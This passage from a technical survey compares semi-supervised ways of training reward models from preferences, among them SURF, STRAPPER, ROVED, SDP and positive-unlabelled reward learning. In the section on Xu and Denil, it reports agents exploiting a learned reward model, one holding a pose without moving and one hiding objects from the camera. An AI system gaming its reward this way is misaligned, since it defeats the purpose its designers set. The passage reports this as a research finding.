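Kang and colleagues think altered copies have a more fundamental problem, which they illustrate with three driving clips. In the first, a car drives straight and avoids a pedestrian. The second is identical except for one step, in which the car hits the pedestrian. In the third, the car swerves but hits nobody. A person prefers the straight drive to the swerving one, and the swerving drive to the fatal one. The reward model receives almost the same input for "straight against swerving" as for "fatal against swerving", but the two pairs have opposite labels. They call this the similarity trap.

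Cropping can turn a correct label into such a trap. Suppose the teacher compares the fatal drive with the crooked one, and the collision comes in the 59th of 60 steps. A 50-step crop of the fatal drive can start at 11 points, and only two of the resulting clips include the collision. The other nine show only good driving, but the label still marks them as worse than the crooked drive.

The theory behind consistency regularisation rules such cases out by assumption. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) proves that self-training with consistency regularisation can correct wrong pseudo-labels if two conditions hold. Under expansion, the examples in each class are well connected, so a small group with wrong labels has neighbours of the same class with correct ones. A model that has to treat neighbours alike can then correct the group. Under separation,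 neighbours almost never belong to different classes. To make this exact, let $\mathcal{B}(x)$ contain every point within a distance $r$ of some altered copy of $x$, and let $G^*$ give the true class. Separation requires

$$P_x\big(\text{some } x'\in\mathcal{B}(x) \text{ has } G^*(x')\neq G^*(x)\big)\le\mu$$

for a very small $\mu$. A slightly rotated photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat, so the condition is plausible for images. It fails for the two driving comparisons, and there consistency regularisation spreads the wrong label as readily as the right one.

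Separation would fail even without fatal steps, because a tiny change can reverse the preference between any two clips of nearly equal value. Those reversals do little harm, because it hardly matters which of the two clips the model ranks higher. The similarity trap is dangerous where a small difference in the input comes with a large difference in value, and how often this happens depends on the task.

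The reward model's design also limits how confident it can be. SURF and PEBBLE keep each step's reward between −1 and 1, and STRAPPER, the method Kang and colleagues propose, builds on both. The straight and fatal drives differ in one step, so their summed rewards can differ by at most 2. If the straight drive beats the crooked one by 1, the crooked one can beat the fatal one by at most 1. A lead of 1 gives a probability of about 0.73, so the model can't give both correct answers a higher probability than that unless the consequences of the collision also show up in later steps. More labels or a different training method wouldn't change this.

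Kang and colleagues also worry about comparing the straight drive directly with the fatal one. The two clips are nearly identical, so a half-trained model predicts about 0.5, which becomes a pseudo-label for a tie. If the model later predicts a probability of 0.9 that the straight drive is better, the old pseudo-label pulls that prediction back towards 0.5 with a gradient of 0.4. SURF avoids this because a prediction of 0.5 never passes its threshold. STRAPPER's loss has no threshold, but Kang and colleagues mention that their implementation drops many unlabelled pairs for low confidence, which would also remove most of these ties.

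### Peer regularisation

STRAPPER trains in rounds. One version of the reward model learns from the teacher's labels and predicts preferences for unlabelled pairs. The next version trains on both sets together and then supplies the pseudo-labels for the round after. Unlike SURF's, these pseudo-labels are probabilities such as 0.7 and not just 0 or 1. To counter the similarity trap, Kang and colleagues subtract a second term from the loss:

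$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{peer}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\tilde{\mathcal{D}}}\big[\ell(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x_1,\,y_2\sim\tilde{\mathcal{D}}}\big[\ell(x_1,y_2)\big].$$

Here $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}$ is the mixed set of labelled and pseudo-labelled pairs, and $x_1$ and $y_2$ come from two examples drawn independently. The label $y_2$ therefore contains no information about the pair $x_1$, and the second term penalises the model for predicting $y_2$ from $x_1$.

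The idea comes from Liu and Guo (2019), in *Peer Loss Functions*, who wanted to train classifiers on wrong labels without knowing how many were wrong. Let $e_1$ be the chance that a true label of 1 turns into a 0, and $e_0$ the chance that a 0 turns into a 1. Write $\tilde y$ for the possibly wrong label. If errors don't depend on the input, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(x,\tilde y)] = (1-e_0-e_1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[e_1\,\ell(x,0)+e_0\,\ell(x,1)\big].$$

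The last part is the distortion due to wrong labels. It doesn't involve the true label, so it is the same when the label comes from an unrelated example. Subtracting the peer term cancels it and leaves $1-e_0-e_1$ times the peer loss on clean labels. With 10% errors in each direction, this factor is 0.8, which scales the loss without moving its minimum.

For a reward model, the formula becomes simpler still. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, show that, on average, the peer term amounts to testing each input against a label drawn at random from the dataset. Let $q$ be the share of labels equal to 1. Substituting cross-entropy gives, for one pair,

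$$-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)+q\log p+(1-q)\log(1-p) = -(y-q)\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -(y-q)\,\Delta.$$

The logarithms simplify to the reward gap $\Delta$. Which clip counts as segment 1 is arbitrary, so $q$ should be close to 0.5. A label of 1 then contributes $-\Delta/2$ to the loss, and a label of 0 contributes $+\Delta/2$. The gradient with respect to $\Delta$ therefore has a constant magnitude of 0.5, however certain the model already is, whereas the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy shrinks as the prediction improves.

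That is the source of the STRAPPER paper's theorem that an optimal solution can't give both outcomes a probability above zero. Taken literally, no reward model can meet this condition, because finite rewards always give the losing segment some probability of winning. If rewards are bounded between −1 and 1, the largest possible gap between two 50-step segments is 100, which still leaves a probability of about $4\times10^{-44}$. Cheng and colleagues prove a very similar theorem and interpret its two-class case as a limit in which one probability tends to 1. In a bounded reward model, the constant pull drives rewards towards −1 and 1, but no further.

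The formula also gives zero force at a pseudo-label of exactly 0.5, so peer regularisation does not break a tie. At 0.6, the force is only 0.1, but it never fades, and the model moves towards certainty that segment 1 is better. The model therefore becomes more confident in whichever segment the earlier model rated higher. This helps to tell the straight drive from the fatal one if the earlier model ranked them correctly, and makes the mistake worse if it didn't.

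Cheng and colleagues put an adjustable weight $\beta$ on the peer term, while STRAPPER in effect fixes it at 1. With a weight of 0.5 and $q=0.5$, a pseudo-label of 0.7 would move the prediction to 0.9 and no further. Their full method also uses the regulariser to identify examples that are probably mislabelled, then trains on those examples without their labels.

The argument from wrong labels fits preference learning poorly. Kang and colleagues reason that the errors in pseudo-labels come from the training process and so don't depend on the data. But according to the similarity trap, errors are concentrated on pairs that look alike but differ in value. Liu and Guo assume that errors are equally likely for all inputs with the same true label, and they leave other kinds of error to future work. Balanced labels weaken the argument further. Under a loss that only counts mistakes, an unrelated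 label that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 differs from any prediction half the time, so the peer term would be constant and have no effect. Any effect it has in STRAPPER comes from how it changes confidence under cross-entropy.

### Locomotion and manipulation

Before testing peer regularisation, Kang and colleagues added four existing semi-supervised methods to PEBBLE. One was pseudo-labelling with a fixed threshold, as in SURF, and the other three used consistency regularisation. The team ran each method three times on two locomotion tasks (the walker with 100 labels and the four-legged robot with 1,000) and two manipulation tasks (Window Open with 400 labels and Button Press with 2,000).

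All four methods improved on PEBBLE in locomotion, where the three consistency methods matched or beat plain pseudo-labelling, but those three performed poorly in manipulation. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity trap, since a robot arm has to handle objects precisely and a slight error can ruin the attempt, whereas a walker can usually recover from one.

The pattern fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. To make an altered copy, these methods multiplied the state by a random factor between 0.995 and 1.005, which moves an object 60 centimetres from the origin by at most 3 millimetres. The scripted teacher's answer would change only if the two clips were almost tied or if the reward jumped within those 3 millimetres. Recalculating the teacher's label for the altered pairs would show how often this happens. Manipulation tasks can also evidently benefit from some kinds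 of consistency. In Park and colleagues' ablation, cropping improved results on Window Open with the same budget of 400 labels, and even STRAPPER uses SURF's cropping.

With peer regularisation, STRAPPER roughly matched or beat SURF and PEBBLE on four manipulation tasks, again with three runs each. On the two locomotion tasks, peer regularisation lowered performance. Kang and colleagues suggest that small differences rarely cause failure in locomotion, so the similarity trap does little harm there. They also suggest that the extra term makes the agent explore too little.

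Another possible cause is the linear loss. If the model could set each step's reward freely between −1 and 1, the best value would be 1 for any step that occurs more often in preferred segments than in rejected ones, and −1 for any step that occurs more often in rejected ones. Such an all-or-nothing reward may be good enough for opening a window, but a walker has to learn which of two decent gaits is better, and it can't learn that from a reward that is already at its maximum for both.

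Three runs are too few to establish small differences, and Kang and colleagues explain the locomotion results only after the fact. Someone with a new task would have to guess whether small mistakes are fatal before deciding whether to use peer regularisation.

### Newer ways to produce the labels

SURF generates pseudo-labels with the same weights it then trains on them, so early mistakes can be reinforced. *PerSPL* (2026), which trains reward models for individual users, counters this in several ways. It first trains on real labels only. In each later round, it trains on the real labels and a fixed set of pseudo-labels, then replaces all the pseudo-labels and restarts the model from random weights, so mistakes can carry over only through the labels. It also fits a calibration function to each user's real labels and applies it before deciding which predictions to trust. This addresses the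 weak link between confidence and accuracy in SURF, though a calibration fitted to very few labels would be unreliable. In PEBBLE's loop, restarting the model could also change the agent's rewards abruptly after each round.

Other recent methods use a second model. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) builds on PEBBLE but takes most of its labels from a vision-language embedding model, which turns images and text into vectors that can be compared. Its method, ROVED, scores each video frame by how closely it matches a task description such as "open the door". It sums the scores over each segment and labels the segment with the larger sum as better.

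ROVED then checks each label against the reward model. If the two roughly agree, ROVED uses the label. If the reward model gives the label a probability below 0.001, ROVED reverses it, which is equivalent to using the reward model's own pseudo-label at SURF's stricter threshold of 0.999. ROVED may send the pairs in between to the teacher, as far as the budget allows. It also uses the teacher's answers to train two small added layers that adapt the embeddings to the task.

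On most of eight Meta-World tasks, with five runs each, ROVED matched PEBBLE with half as many teacher labels. It needed 64% fewer labels on Button Press, 67% fewer on Sweep Into and 80% fewer on Drawer Open. The embedding model failed when it supplied the rewards alone. Without adaptation to the teacher's answers, ROVED's success rate rose and then fell. SURF, given the same small numbers of labels, made moderate gains over PEBBLE but trailed ROVED on every task.

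This comparison is not entirely fair to SURF, because ROVED has two additional sources of information. It uses a written description of the task, which is direct evidence about what the person wants, and an embedding model that has learned from large numbers of captioned images what an open door looks like. SURF's pseudo-labels contain only what the reward model has already learned from the teacher's answers. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024) replaces the human teacher with a language model, which reads text descriptions of trajectories, labels them and invents additional trajectories for comparison. The accuracy of its labels remains limited.

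For fixed datasets, *LEASE* (2024) accepts a pseudo-label only if the reward model's prediction has high confidence and low uncertainty. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead creates pseudo-labels by matching unlabelled segments to labelled ones.

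## Can unlabelled trajectories simply be assumed good, or bad?

SURF and STRAPPER work only if the reward model already predicts some preferences correctly. A fixed rule doesn't need those predictions, because it treats all the unlabelled behaviour as good, or all of it as bad, from the start. Researchers have reported large improvements over PEBBLE with each rule, even on the same task with a four-legged robot.

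### Every unqueried trajectory as a preferred one

Verma and colleagues assume that a person would prefer any trajectory the agent has produced but never asked about, though they don't specify what the person would prefer it to. They themselves call this assumption paternalistic. They train on it with a triplet margin loss, which pushes an anchor closer to a positive example than to a negative one by at least a set margin. Other methods apply this kind of loss to learned representations of trajectories, but Verma and colleagues apply it directly to the predicted rewards.

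Write $\mathbf{R}(\tau)$ for the list of rewards that the model gives to the steps of $\tau$. The unlabelled trajectory $\tau$ is the anchor. In each labelled comparison, the preferred segment $\tau_g$ is the positive example and the rejected segment $\tau_b$ is the negative one. With a margin $m$, the loss for one comparison is

$$\mathcal{L}^{t} = \max\big(0,\; \lVert \mathbf{R}(\tau)-\mathbf{R}(\tau_g)\rVert^2 - \lVert \mathbf{R}(\tau)-\mathbf{R}(\tau_b)\rVert^2 + m\big).$$

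The method averages this over the labelled comparisons and the unlabelled trajectories. The second distance is not squared in Verma and colleagues' printed formula, which is probably a misprint.

Suppose the model scores three segments of three steps each. It gives the unlabelled one rewards of (0.2, 0.1, 0.3), the preferred one (0.6, 0.5, 0.7) and the rejected one (0.1, 0.1, 0.2). The unlabelled segment differs from the preferred one by 0.4 at every step, so the squared distance between them is 0.48. Its squared distance from the rejected one is 0.02. With a margin of 1, the loss is 0.48 − 0.02 + 1 = 1.46. The printed formula gives 0.48 − 0.14 + 1 = 1.34.

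A gradient step changes the predicted rewards of all three segments. Suppose each step's reward can move freely and the step size is 0.1. With both distances squared, the unlabelled segment's sum rises from 0.6 to 0.88, as the assumption requires. But the loss also pulls the preferred segment towards the unlabelled one, so the preferred segment's sum falls from 1.8 to 1.56. The rejected segment's sum falls from 0.4 to 0.36, so the gap between the two segments the teacher compared shrinks from 1.4 to 1.2.

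The cross-entropy loss on the same comparison would widen that gap by about 0.12. Verma and colleagues weight the cross-entropy loss by 1 and the triplet loss by 0.5, so in this example the two effects nearly cancel. Once the unlabelled segment's sum passes the midpoint between the other two, the triplet loss also widens the gap.

The gradient with respect to the unlabelled segment's rewards is $2(\mathbf{R}(\tau_b)-\mathbf{R}(\tau_g))$, which doesn't depend on the segment $\tau$ itself, so a given comparison pushes every unlabelled segment equally until it clears the margin. If the other two segments in the example stay fixed, the unlabelled one needs rewards of about (0.75, 0.54, 0.85) to clear it. These total about 2.15, more than the preferred segment's 1.8. Segments that already clear the margin get no push, so the loss mainly raises the rewards of the segments that the model rates worst,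 even when those low ratings are correct.

The missing square matters if the code follows the printed formula. Suppose the agent produces an excellent segment late in training, with a reward of 0.9 at every step. The labelled comparison comes from early in training, when the preferred segment earned 0.2 per step and the rejected one 0.1. With both distances squared, the loss slightly raises the excellent segment's rewards. Under the printed formula, the loss lowers those rewards because the pull towards the preferred segment outweighs the push away from the rejected one.

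### Same total, different order

Comparing rewards step by step can also penalise the model when it already gives the preferred and unlabelled segments the same total reward. The reward lists (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) both add up to 2, so the Bradley–Terry model gives each segment an even chance of being preferred to the other, but their squared distance is 4. If the first list belongs to the preferred segment, the second to the unlabelled one, and the rejected segment earns 0 throughout, the triplet loss is 4 − 2 + 1 = 3. Two clips of the same gait could easily produce such lists if one starts half a stride later.

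The triplet loss also contains no information about which direction is better. Reversing the sign of every reward in the first example leaves all the distances unchanged, so the loss is still 1.46, even though the preferred segment now scores −1.8 and the rejected one −0.4. Only the cross-entropy loss changes, rising from 0.22 to 1.62. The direction in which the triplet loss moves the unlabelled segments therefore depends on the teacher's labels.

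The assumption is hardest to defend early in training, when PEBBLE's buffer holds mostly exploratory behaviour. Ties aside, half the segments in the labelled comparisons lost, and the unqueried segments come from the same buffer, so being unqueried is no reason to think them better. The assumption becomes more plausible as the agent improves, since a competent walker's latest behaviour would probably beat most of the clips the teacher rejected earlier. But the triplet loss uses the whole buffer, including the early exploration.

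Verma and colleagues object that SURF discards information when it turns predicted rewards into a hard preference label. Their own rule arguably discards more, because it puts every unlabelled segment on the preferred side whatever the model predicts. The rule may still help exploration. If the model gives high rewards to behaviour the teacher hasn't judged, the agent will produce more of it, and the teacher may then get to judge it. Verma and colleagues call the assumption optimistic, but they don't test whether it helps exploration.

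### Distances measured in actions

Their second loss shapes the reward model's representation and needs no assumption about what people prefer. It uses the output of the model's second-to-last layer, $R_e(s)$, as a vector for each state. The distance between two of these vectors should reflect how many actions the agent takes to get from one state to the other. For states $s_i$ and $s_j$ from the same trajectory, with $j>i$, the loss is

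$$\mathcal{L}^{a} = \big(\lVert R_e(s_i)-R_e(s_j)\rVert^2 - (j-i)\big)^2,$$

averaged over many such pairs. If two states are five actions apart and their vectors have a squared distance of 2, the loss is $(2-5)^2 = 9$, and a gradient step moves the vectors further apart.

The number of actions between two states depends on the policy. A poor walking policy may need 40 actions to take a step that a good one completes in 15. Older trajectories in the buffer come from earlier policies, so Verma and colleagues use only the last $k$ trajectories.

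The final layer turns these vectors into rewards, so moving two states' vectors closer together limits how much their rewards can differ. Once the distances are right, the rewards of two states $d$ actions apart can differ by at most $\lVert w\rVert\sqrt{d}$, where $w$ is the layer's weight vector. A label about one state therefore affects the predictions for states a few actions away. This helps when value changes gradually along a trajectory, but makes it harder to give very different rewards to states just before and just after a collision.

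The distances can't always be right. A walker with a steady gait may return to the same pose every 20 actions. The network gives identical states identical vectors, so the distance between them is zero, while the target is 20. Distance is also the same in both directions, but a robot can fall over in a few actions and need many more to get up. In these cases, training can only reach a compromise.

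The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{reward}} = \mathcal{L}^{\text{CE}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}^{t} + 3\,\mathcal{L}^{a},$$

where $\mathcal{L}^{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss on the teacher's labels. Verma and colleagues chose the weights to keep the three terms at a similar scale.

### Two tasks and a disputed comparison

Verma and colleagues added both losses to PEBBLE and tested it on two tasks, using a perfect scripted teacher and 50-step segments. In Quadruped-Walk, a four-legged robot has to walk. With 1,000 labels, PEBBLE ended with a return of about 400, while soft actor-critic with the true reward reached about 980. PEBBLE with the two added losses matched soft actor-critic and beat it for part of training. In Sweep-Into, a robot arm has to sweep an object into a hole. With 10,000 labels, PEBBLE with the added losses succeeded almost every time and easily beat the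 original PEBBLE.

Each loss alone also beat PEBBLE on both tasks, and the two together did substantially better than either. Since the action-distance loss helped on its own, part of the improvement does not depend on assuming that unqueried behaviour is good.

These results are promising but limited. Verma and colleagues don't report the number of runs, the margin or the value of $k$. They present the work as preliminary and leave tests on the walker, the cheetah and more manipulation tasks for later.

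Their PEBBLE baseline may also have been unusually weak. Its return of 400 is about 0.41 of soft actor-critic's return. Metcalf and colleagues found higher normalised returns for PEBBLE on the same task, 0.56 with only 500 labels and 0.94 with 2,000, even though they averaged over all of training.

Verma and colleagues relied on SURF's published results rather than running their own comparison. They put SURF's success rate on Sweep-Into at about 75%. On Quadruped, they state that SURF reached about half the return of soft actor-critic and showed no gain over PEBBLE. Park and colleagues describe the same Quadruped results as a significant improvement over PEBBLE.

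A later experiment also suggests a gain. *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2025) compared both methods on Quadruped-Walk with 500 labels. SURF's final return averaged 551 and PEBBLE's 350, but with only five runs each, the 95% confidence intervals extended more than 200 points on either side. SURF probably helps on this task, though by an uncertain amount, so the claim that it showed no gain is doubtful. It did finish far behind the agent trained on the true reward.

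### Poor behaviour with the minimum reward

Muslimani and Taylor make the opposite assumption in Sub-optimal Data Pre-training (SDP), but only about behaviour they expect to be poor. They define a trajectory as sub-optimal if the true reward at every step is within a small distance of the minimum, $r(s_t,a_t)-r_{\min}<\epsilon$. Checking this requires the true reward, so they instead collect 50,000 transitions from a random policy and assume that it performs badly. They label every transition with the minimum reward, which is 0 in their tasks.

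SDP first uses these transitions to pre-train the reward model. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted reward and the minimum:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{pre}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{sub}}}\big[(\hat r_\psi(s,a)-r_{\min})^2\big].$$

An untrained reward model gives random values to random behaviour. This step brings those values to about 0, a level that comparisons alone can't set.

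SDP's second step puts the same transitions into the agent's replay buffer. The agent then acts and trains, typically for the number of steps between two feedback sessions, before the teacher sees anything. This changes its policy and produces new behaviour. The teacher compares only segments from the new behaviour, so no labels are wasted on the random data.

From then on, training proceeds as in PEBBLE or a similar method. The model no longer trains on the zero labels, so the teacher's labels can override their effect, and PEBBLE's relabelling replaces the zeros in the buffer. SDP's assumption therefore mainly affects the start of training, whereas the triplet loss applies its assumption in every update.

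### Thirty-six comparisons and sixteen people

Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four methods: PEBBLE; SURF; RUNE, which rewards exploration where the reward models disagree; and MRN, which trains the reward model partly on how well the critic fits the teacher's preferences. They ran each method with and without SDP on nine tasks, using a scripted teacher and five runs per setting. The versions without SDP also received the random transitions, so the comparison separates the effect of how SDP uses them from the effect of having more data.

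The table gives mean final results for PEBBLE, as returns for the first four tasks and as success rates for the rest.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with SDP | Significant improvement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Cartpole-Swingup | 48 | 226 | 534 | Yes |
| Walker-Walk | 100 | 174 | 490 | Yes |
| Cheetah-Run | 200 | 583 | 705 | Only over the whole run |
| Quadruped-Walk | 500 | 350 | 753 | Yes |
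| Hammer | 7,500 | 10% | 66% | Yes |
| Door Unlock | 500 | 42% | 80% | Only over the whole run |
| Door Lock | 500 | 38% | 80% | Yes |
| Drawer Open | 1,000 | 4% | 36% | Yes |
| Window Open | 200 | 34% | 54% | No |

Across all four methods, SDP significantly improved either the final result or the average over training in 23 of 36 comparisons. If SDP had no effect, chance would probably produce two to four significant results, so the overall improvement is real. The p-values for RUNE and SURF on Door Unlock appear to be swapped, but correcting this would leave the total at 23. With PEBBLE, eight of the nine tasks improved significantly. With SURF, which already trains on unlabelled behaviour, four tasks did, or five after the correction.

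Muslimani and Taylor also report that SDP never significantly reduced performance. Their p-values appear to come from one-sided tests, which can detect only improvement, but where SDP did worse, the decrease is still far from significant. For example, the mean success rate on Door Lock with RUNE fell from 62% to 40%, but the runs varied too much to draw a conclusion.

A reward model can fit the pre-training data perfectly by predicting 0 for everything, so it isn't obvious what it learns. Muslimani and Taylor tried setting all the network's weights to zero, which gives the same output without training. This did much worse, as did pre-training on 50,000 random vectors in place of real transitions. The model apparently has to learn what poor behaviour looks like, not just predict 0 everywhere. SDP did worse with 5,000 random transitions than with 15,000 or 50,000. In these ablations, using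 only the pre-training or only the additions to the buffer also did worse than using both.

The poor behaviour can come from a different task. In three experiments, the transitions came from policies partly trained on a related task with the same robot, such as standing when the target task was walking. These policies earned 15% to 20% of a fully trained policy's score. SDP did about as well with their data as with data from the target task.

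Muslimani and Taylor also tested SDP with 16 people. Seven trained a pendulum to swing up and balance, with 40 preference labels each, and twelve trained a cart to balance a pole, with 48 each; three people did both. SDP significantly beat PEBBLE on both tasks, in either the final return or the average over training, and on the cart task it did about as well with people as with the scripted teacher. Muslimani and Taylor chose these easy tasks because they need few labels, and the instructions told participants which behaviour to favour. Twelve of the participants worked or studied in AI. Still, this is more direct evidence than most such methods have. In Muslimani and Taylor's survey of 45 preference-learning studies, fewer than half had tested their method on people other than the authors.

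### Opposite assumptions about the same behaviour

The two rules conflict most clearly over PEBBLE's initial exploration. On six of the nine tasks, SDP also gives this behaviour the minimum reward, whereas Verma and colleagues treat the same kind of behaviour as something a person would prefer.

Yet both methods improved on PEBBLE in Quadruped-Walk. Their settings differ too much for a direct comparison, and the action-distance loss accounts for some of one method's improvement. But the improvement from the triplet loss may have little to do with whether its assumption is true. It could come from constraining rewards that PEBBLE leaves almost arbitrary, or from the exploration that optimistic rewards encourage. Swapping the preferred and rejected segments in the triplet loss would test this. If the reversed version still beat PEBBLE, the assumption would not be the reason for the improvement.

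SDP's assumption is better supported because the origin of its data is known. Muslimani and Taylor checked the true rewards for the cheetah and found that every random transition earned less than 0.007, out of a maximum of 1. On the four-legged robot, however, some random transitions earned almost the maximum. SDP still raised the final return there from 350 to 753, perhaps because the teacher's labels could later correct the rewards wrongly set to zero.

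### When a zero label does harm

Labelling every transition with zero fails if the behaviour is good. SDP failed when Muslimani and Taylor gave it transitions from a fully trained cheetah and labelled them this way. In a walker test that used numerical ratings instead of comparisons, performance also suffered when they kept the zeros in the buffer fixed while the reward model changed.

Zero labels can nevertheless work in offline reinforcement learning, even when many of them are wrong. Yu and colleagues study an agent that trains on a fixed dataset in which only some transitions have numerical rewards. They give the rest a reward of 0, after shifting the scale so that 0 is the minimum. Let $f(s,a)$ be the share of the records of a state-action pair that have a true reward. The average reward in the combined dataset is then

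$$\bar r(s,a) = f(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

If someone labels a random 10% of the data, $f$ is about 0.1 everywhere. Every average reward shrinks to a tenth of its true value, but the best policy stays the same, so the method gains the extra information about how the environment behaves without being harmed by the wrong rewards.

Zero labels can mislead the agent when $f$ varies between actions. Suppose one action has a true reward of 0.5 and all its records have labels, while a better action has a true reward of 0.9 but labels on only half its records. Counting missing labels as zero, the average rewards are 0.5 and 0.45, so the agent learns to choose the worse action. Yu and colleagues prove a bound that accounts for both this reward bias and the benefit of a larger dataset. The bias term grows linearly with the effective length of the task, while the error from limited data grows with the square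 of that length. Zero labels are therefore most likely to help on long tasks with few labelled transitions and many unlabelled ones.

In their experiments on a simulated one-legged hopper, the results depended heavily on the data. Each setting had 10,000 labelled transitions and about a million unlabelled ones. Scores are averaged over ten runs and scaled so that 100 matches an expert.

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled only | Zero labels | True rewards for all |
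|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 112.3 |
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 69.8 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 102.8 |

Labelling transitions with zero reward did the most harm in the setting where those labels were most accurate. Adding random behaviour with zero rewards to medium-quality data cut the score from 28.7 to 9.9, though true rewards for the same transitions would have raised it to 38.9. The score also fell when medium-quality unlabelled data were added to labelled expert data, which contradicts Yu and colleagues' claim that the extra data help in this setting. True rewards gave almost the same result there, so the wrong rewards didn't cause the drop.

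Giving unlabelled trajectories a reward of 0 helped most when that reward was badly wrong. When the labelled data were random, adding expert trajectories with a reward of 0 raised the score from 9.6 to 95.9. The offline algorithm keeps the agent close to the recorded actions, as in Li and colleagues' experiments with false rewards, so the agent partly imitates the expert.

Yu and colleagues also compared zero labels with a learned reward model. On four Meta-World tasks, the average success rate was 33% with labelled data only, 41% with a learned reward model and 56% with zero labels. True rewards for all the data gave 59%. In these multi-task experiments, about 60% of the unlabelled data succeeded at the task, so more than half the zero labels were wrong. Yu and colleagues argue that zero labels did better than the reward model because they can only underestimate rewards. A learned model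 can also overestimate them, and the policy then learns to exploit those errors.

They also reduced the damage by keeping only those unlabelled transitions that the current value estimates rate highly compared with the labelled ones. This raised the score from 9.9 to 33.2 in the worst hopper setting and the success rate to 71% on the four Meta-World tasks.

This approach doesn't carry over directly to PEBBLE. Muslimani and Taylor put random transitions with zero rewards into the walker's buffer, as Yu and colleagues do, but left out the pre-training. The final return was 104, about a quarter of SDP's. Wrong rewards are less harmful offline because a rule keeps the agent near recorded behaviour, whereas PEBBLE's agent explores freely without such a rule.

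### A mixture of successes and failures

Most replay buffers contain both good and bad behaviour, and the proportions change as the agent learns. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) therefore treats the agent's experience as a mixture of the two, and uses an existing method for training a classifier from positive and unlabelled examples.

Let $\eta$ be the share of successes in the unlabelled data. Write $L^1(\cdot)$ for the average loss from classifying a set of examples as successes, and $L^0(\cdot)$ for the average loss from classifying it as failures. With labelled successes $P$ and labelled failures $N$, the total loss would be

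$$\eta\,L^1(P) + (1-\eta)\,L^0(N).$$

Nobody has labelled the failures, but the unlabelled set $U$ contains successes and failures in known proportions. It follows that $L^0(U) = \eta L^0(P) + (1-\eta)L^0(N)$. Rearranging this gives the missing term from data that are available:

$$(1-\eta)\,L^0(N) = L^0(U) - \eta\,L^0(P).$$

Suppose classifying the unlabelled clips as failures gives an average loss of 1.2, and classifying known successes as failures gives 2.0. If 40% of the unlabelled clips are successes, they contribute 0.4 × 2.0 = 0.8 of the 1.2, which leaves 0.4 for the failures. If someone wrongly sets $\eta$, the assumed share of successes, to 0.7, the remainder is 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2, even though the loss can't be negative. A flexible neural network can also push the estimate below zero by overfitting. Xu and Denil limit how far below zero the estimate can go.

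They first apply the method to adversarial imitation, which trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's demonstrations from the agent's behaviour and rewards the agent when the classifier mistakes its behaviour for the expert's. This training treats everything the agent does as a failure. As the agent improves, the classifier has to separate the agent's successes from the expert's, which it does using irrelevant details. On a task in which a robot arm lifts an object, the standard classifier increasingly rejected expert demonstrations that it hadn't trained on, while the version with $\eta=0.5$ continued to accept them.

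Their second application is closer to PEBBLE. A reward model learns from states with numerical rewards, and a separate classifier $D$ estimates whether its prediction for a new state is reliable. The states with known rewards are the positive examples, and the agent's experience is the unlabelled mixture. The agent receives

$$\hat r(s) = \begin{cases} r_\phi(s) & \text{if } D(s)>0.5,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

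This assumption is more cautious than either fixed rule. Unfamiliar behaviour earns nothing only where the classifier finds the reward model unreliable.

Xu and Denil tested this on a walker and on two robot-arm tasks, lifting an object and stacking cubes, with five runs each. The reward models used camera images. Without the reliability classifier, the agents exploited the reward model. One earned high rewards for holding a walking pose without moving. On the stacking task, an agent moved its arm to hide the objects from the camera. In lifting, agents trained with the classifier performed about as well as those trained on the true reward. The method also did best in stacking.

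The weak point is the choice of $\eta$. On the lifting task, 0.5 worked best in both applications. In the imitation experiments, the classifier rejected nearly everything when $\eta$ was low and accepted nearly everything when it was high. Xu and Denil point out that the right value should rise as the agent improves, but they keep it fixed throughout training. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) applies the same loss to fixed datasets and also sets $\eta$ to 0.5 throughout.

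In these terms, Verma and colleagues set $\eta$ to 1, while SDP sets it to 0 for the random data. An intermediate value would be more realistic for most of an agent's experience, but preference labels alone don't provide the positive examples that the loss needs, because a teacher can prefer one clip to another without judging either a success. Using the method with PEBBLE would require the teacher to also label whether the robot did the task in some of the clips.

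## Can unlabelled transitions teach the reward model how the environment behaves?

Every transition in the replay buffer records the state that followed an action, whether or not a teacher has labelled it. Metcalf and colleagues use these transitions in REED (Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics), which trains part of the reward model to predict the next state. This training does not require guessing whether unlabelled behaviour is good or bad, because the buffer already contains the correct next state.

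Ordinary reward training gives the model no information about what an action led to. Metcalf and colleagues think people judge outcomes more than isolated movements. If so, a model that has learned about outcomes should be able to extend one label to other states and actions with similar results.

### Predicting the next state

REED encodes the state and the action separately. For the walker, the state becomes a vector of 20 numbers and the action a vector of 10. A larger network combines them into a representation $z(s_t,a_t)$ of 256 numbers, which feeds two linear layers. One predicts the encoding of the next state, and the other produces the reward, which a final function keeps between −1 and 1.

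A short calculation, not in the paper, shows how the first task can help the second. Write $f(s)$ for the encoding of a state and $D$ for the matrix of the layer that predicts it. Once that layer predicts well, $D\,z(s_t,a_t)\approx f(s_{t+1})$. If what the person values is a linear function of the next state's encoding, with weights $v$, then

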